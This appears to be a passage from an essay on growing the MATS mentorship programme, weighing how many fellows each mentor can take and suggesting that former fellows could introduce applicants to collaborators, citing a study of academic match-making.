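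Suppose MATS runs two cohorts a year and one fellow in ten later becomes a mentor. If no mentors leave, that adds 24 a year to the current 100, an increase of 24%. A twentyfold rise in applications over three years is growth of about 170% a year, so the programme would have to turn away a growing share of applicants even if their average quality stayed the same.

The programme could offer 300 places instead of 120 if each mentor took three fellows instead of an average of 1.2. A mentor with six hours a week would then have two hours for each fellow instead of five. But a busy mentor may be tempted to hand over a finished plan, which would bring the drawbacks of any hierarchical team. Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own research, and no one has measured whether the field gains more from the fellows' work than it loses from mentors doing less research.

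Introductions take much less of a senior researcher's time than supervision does, an email instead of several hours a week. *Academic match-makers in sociology* (2026) reports that the share of scientists who bring two of their own co-authors together rose from under 0.5% in 1980 to nearly 4% in 2019. Part of the rise may reflect larger teams, which give people more co-authors to introduce. Half of scientists with over 100 publications had made such an introduction at least once, but people with fewer than 45 publications made up nearly 80% of all match-makers. A former fellow who isn't ready to supervise anyone could therefore still introduce a new applicant to a suitable collaborator.
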